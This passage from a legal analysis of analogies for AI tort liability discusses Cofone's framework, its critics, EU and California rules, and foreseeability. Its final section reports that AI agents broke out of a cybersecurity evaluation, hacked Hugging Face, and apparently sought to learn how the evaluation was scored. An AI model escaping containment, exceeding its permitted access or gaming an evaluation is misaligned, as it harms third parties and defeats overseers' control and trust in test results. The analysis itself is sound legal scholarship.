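Cofone also applies the framework to films, classifying Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, and the Autobots in *Transformers* as adults, Wall-E as a child, and the Sentinels in *The Matrix* as wild animals. Cofone thinks audiences see them the same way, which is some evidence that people notice and respond to these traits. But film-makers design characters to produce such reactions, and Cofone says reactions do not settle what a robot deserves. Audiences accept that Samantha is conscious because the story presents her that way, but a judge assessing a real system would have no story to rely on. Seeing Wall-E as a child does not settle who should pay if he injures someone.

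## Rival accounts and the article's reception

Two years after *Servers and Waiters* appeared, Anat Lior (2020) summarised Cofone's framework in a long footnote in *AI Entities as AI Agents* and made two objections to it. Cofone had presented the work at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, where Lior was a fellow, and both thank Balkin for help.

Lior objects that a person who wants a particular analog can adjust the ratings until they produce it. A computer scientist and a lawyer can also honestly rate the same system differently. The criticism is fair because the framework has no procedure for assigning ratings. But Lior's own proposal, which treats AI systems like employees, leaves a similar choice open, because somebody has to decide who the employer is.

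Lior also thinks it is premature to compare AI systems with adults or children before they have agency in Cofone's sense. Cofone mostly agrees. The AI systems that the article compares with adults are film characters, and Cofone refuses to treat a self-driving car as a child because its software has no agency.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists *Servers and Waiters* in a footnote among recent work on artificial agents but does not discuss it. Other writers on AI liability start from different premises, and readers can find their disagreements with Cofone only by comparing the positions.

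### Whether to argue by analogy

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner objected in 2006 that analogies hide the policy behind a decision by drawing the reader's attention to the cases being compared rather than the reasons for treating them alike. Cofone quotes this objection in a footnote but doesn't answer it there.

The self-driving car illustrates Posner's point. The best reason for making the manufacturer pay was that its programmers could prevent crashes most cheaply, and a judge who wrote only that the car resembled a dog would have left that reason out. Cofone's ratings help somewhat because they require the judge to name the trait that makes two things alike, but they help less when that trait is not the reason for the borrowed rule, as with unpredictability and wild animals.

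Cofone defends analogy by citing Sunstein, who argues that it suits a system based on precedent and lets the law change as moral views change. Cofone also cites the legal scholar Emily Sherwin, who argues that a judge who consults past cases draws on the work of many others, which tends to correct individual bias. These advantages matter most while people still disagree about what special rules for AI should look like.

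Rebecca Crootof made a different objection in an article on autonomous weapons. According to Lior, Crootof argued that analogies misrepresent some features of a new technology and discourage lawyers from imagining rules that fit it better. Courts may also keep an analogy after the technology has changed and the analogy no longer fits. Lior cites Kyle Graham's finding that courts did this with early airplane accidents and with defamation on radio and television. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1926 that metaphors in law begin by liberating thought but "end often by enslaving it".

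Crootof's objection also applies to Cofone's table. A company can copy a program thousands of times and change every copy overnight, which nobody can do with a dog. The table has no column for either difference, and a court that had chosen the dog analogy might overlook both.

Cofone concedes that people may disagree about which analogy fits, and that a judge may rely too heavily on one and misunderstand the technology. Cofone considers the risk worth taking unless analogies do more harm than having no starting point. The test is sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply it.

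Lior replies to the critics that lawyers will use analogies anyway and that nobody has offered a better alternative. Courts can also test an analogy against new cases and drop it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit compared using another company's trademark in a website's hidden tags to putting up a misleading billboard on a highway. A year later, a federal court in New York questioned whether the comparison suited such tags. A bad analogy therefore need not last, although a later correction does little for the party who lost the first case.

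### The employee instead of the animal

Lior accepts the use of analogies but rejects Cofone's comparison of AI systems to animals. People have tamed only some species, but they program and train every AI system for some purpose, so all AI systems are in a sense domesticated. Since nobody can fully explain how these systems reach their decisions, Lior finds it arbitrary to call one tame and another wild. Animals also have their own needs, while people make AI systems to serve human purposes.

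Lior adds that the distinction makes no practical difference, because both kinds of animal lead to strict liability. This goes too far, because under the "one free bite" rule a dog's owner, unlike a tiger's owner, may escape strict liability for the first accident. The argument about training is better, though Cofone could answer that "wild" refers only to a system's ratings.

Lior would instead treat an AI system as an employee, or "servant" in older legal language. The system is judgment-proof, meaning that suing it is pointless because it has no money. The person or company behind it should therefore pay, as an employer does, even if they were not careless. Lior argues that they are best able to take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system.

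The six analogs in Cofone's table do not include an employee. They are all kinds of beings or things, while employment is a relationship. A courier has the same traits on a day off as at work, but the employer pays only for accidents at work. Rating a machine's traits therefore could not lead a judge to Lior's analogy of AI to an employee. Cofone does discuss vicarious liability, but ties it to control and expects it to matter most for future systems that have agency, whereas Lior would apply it now.

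Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI partly because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and a program has no legal duties to breach. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) proposes judging the machine's outward behaviour by the standard of a reasonable person. For example, if a self-driving car drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, whoever deployed it would be liable, provided that it was doing the job they gave it. The machine would count as a legal agent but not a legal person.

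Huberman's reason is that a company may now have to pay if it does a job carelessly itself, yet avoid liability if it uses a machine that does the job equally badly. Under this proposal, the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot would not have to prove what the programmers foresaw. The standard will be harder to apply when a machine does something no human could do, or does it faster than any human could.

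Huberman also rejects the wild-animal comparison for most autonomous machines. Keeping a tiger adds an unusual danger to ordinary life, while a self-driving car may be safer than the human driver it replaces.

American law does not recognise programs as agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law of agency published in 2006, treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Lior points out that the Restatement describes programs this way only "at present", and thinks the technology has since outgrown that description. Kolt notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support of its position and no earlier scholarship against it.

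*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises legal scholars for applying a "duck test", because software that looks and acts like an agent is not necessarily one in law. Cofone similarly warned that something that barks like a dog is not necessarily a dog. *Using Agency Law* also recalls that Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That argument would not excuse companies under Lior's proposal, because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs.

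Kolt uses the law of agency mainly as a source of ideas about authority, loyalty and delegation, and does not examine whether it applies to AI agents. In a footnote, Kolt mentions one possible way to settle that dispute, which is to treat the case for applying it as stronger when the system is more autonomous. But Kolt also quotes Simon Chesterman, who thinks the doctrine stops being useful just when autonomy becomes a problem, because a principal is not liable for what an agent does without actual or apparent authority.

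Chesterman's objection is less convincing for accidents. Huberman explains that employers can be liable even for conduct they have forbidden, if it was an improper way of doing the job. Kolt also doubts that payment, monitoring and penalties will control AI agents as they control human ones. Even if they don't, vicarious liability can still work because it penalizes the company, which can redesign or withdraw the agent.

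Any rule that makes the deployer pay depends on finding the deployer. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification, which means tying every action of an AI system to some human principal. Their own proposal, a corporation run by AIs, has a precedent in Roman law. Lior explains that a slave could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, which worked rather like a limited company. Ugo Pagallo has suggested a similar arrangement for robots. Lior objects to the slavery comparison because of its history and thinks it adds nothing to the law of agency. But the comparison does add the idea of a separate fund, which limits what the owner can lose and therefore what the victim can recover.

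### Products, services and ordinary carelessness

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch argues that AI systems largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only limited changes. The systems' complexity and opacity cause difficulties, but courts already face similar ones. In medical malpractice cases, for example, courts have to decide whether a treatment caused harm without knowing how the patient would otherwise have recovered.

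In Cofone's scheme this would put most AI systems near the tool, and Lior explains why that might be bad for victims. American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, but faulty software usually runs as its makers wrote it. To prove a design defect, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is hard when nobody can explain the system's decision. A company can cheaply guard against the third kind of claim, failure to warn, with a long list of warnings. Lior still advises victims who can prove a defect to do so.

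Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This could help victims considerably, because a manufacturer is liable for such a defect however careful it was, and the victim would not have to propose a better design. But a court would still need a standard for adequate data. If the developer never set one, it is unclear what the data departed from.

Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, still calls AI liability "a largely unpaved area of the law", but courts and legislators have begun to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI over her son's death. Judge Anne Conway, quoted in AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, ruled that the app is a product so far as the claims concern defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She let the claims for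 product liability, negligence and wrongful death proceed without deciding whether the company was liable.

Cofone's hypothetical about Siri encouraging a suicidal user raises a similar problem. Cofone would start with an analogy to the law on dogs, while Conway's approach would separate the assistant's design from the content of its answers. A claim that Apple built Siri without any safeguard for users in distress would probably be about design, but a claim based only on Siri's words might fail as a product liability claim.

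The European Union has gone further through legislation. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely. These rules address much of the European Parliament's earlier worry about machines that learn, and they do not require the law to treat robots as persons or dogs.

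Courts could also treat AI as a service. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that courts would then ask whether the people who designed, deployed and maintained the system met a standard of care, often one taken from a profession such as medicine or law. This is close to Cofone's comparison between devices that people trust and professionals whose advice they rely on.

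Others see no need for a special category. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, defends conventional fault analysis and answers the complaint about complexity by saying that "there's nothing magical about robots". The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the doctrine that lets courts infer carelessness from accidents like Calo's falling barrel. Courts might well infer it when a self-driving car drives off a cliff, and the passenger would then have a claim without the dog analogy. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers whether AI is enough like earlier technologies for existing doctrines, including foreseeability, to handle it.

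### Foreseeing what nobody planned

Both negligence and Cofone's framework rely heavily on foreseeability. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, doubts that they can rely on it so heavily, because people use machine learning precisely to get results they did not specify. Programmers set a goal, and the system works out how to reach it. Rachum-Twaig thinks courts will struggle to say what precautions a reasonable developer should have taken against behaviour that nobody could predict.

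Rachum-Twaig does not favor strict liability either, because manufacturers may be no better than anyone else at predicting the risks. Compulsory insurance has a similar problem, because insurers would not know what premium to charge. Rachum-Twaig would instead presume negligence unless the responsible parties had met certain duties, such as monitoring the system, fitting an emergency brake and continuing to repair the software. If they had, the ordinary rules would apply and the victim would have to prove negligence.

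This moves the question from what the system would do to what people did to limit the damage. The duties would also make control relevant, which Cofone's table leaves out. A means of control such as an emergency brake is useful even if nobody knows why it will be needed.

But Rachum-Twaig may overstate the problem, since the law does not require a defendant to foresee every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, the company with the delivery robot may not be able to foresee a particular shortcut, but it can easily foresee that a robot looking for shortcuts may run into someone.

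Vicarious liability requires even less foresight. Huberman discusses *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunk US Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason. The ship inside fell against the dock and damaged it. Nobody could have foreseen this act, but seamen often crossed the dock drunk, and the court held the government liable because damage to the dock was a characteristic risk of its activity. If the seaman had damaged property in the street on his way back to the ship, the government would not have been liable.

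Neither reply helps when the kind of harm is new. Huberman's test could also become too generous to victims, because almost anything an unpredictable machine does might count as a characteristic risk of using one.

Some defendants may argue instead that the machine acted on its own. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) discuss a Stanford white paper on whether a developer, deployer or user can escape liability with this argument. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's excuse, but defendants may still argue, as in *Palsgraf*, that the harm was unforeseeable.

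### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's claims need not follow the tort rules that Cofone discusses, but they raise the same question about foreseeability.

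OpenAI may not have foreseen the target or the method, but it is much easier to foresee that agents working on hacking tasks might hack something outside the test if the barriers are weak. If foreseeability is judged by that general risk, negligence law can handle the case without any analogy, although a plaintiff would still have to show what better safeguards OpenAI should have used.

The product analogy is less suitable because product liability mainly concerns goods a company has supplied to others, and here OpenAI was running the agents itself.

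Among Cofone's six categories, the wild animal seems closest. The agents were hard to predict and, unlike Mathgen, were known to be able to do damage. They also escaped the environment meant to contain them. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable because tigers are known to be dangerous, rather than because they are unpredictable. On this analogy, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage however good its safeguards were.

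An employee is a better analog for these agents than an escaped tiger, because they were working on a task OpenAI had given them, while an escaped tiger is not carrying out its keeper's instructions. If an employee broke into another company's computers, that would be a wrong, and the remaining question would be whether the break-in was part of the job. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. An employee who broke into an office to learn how the boss would grade a piece of work would be doing the job very badly, but would hardly be pursuing a private purpose.
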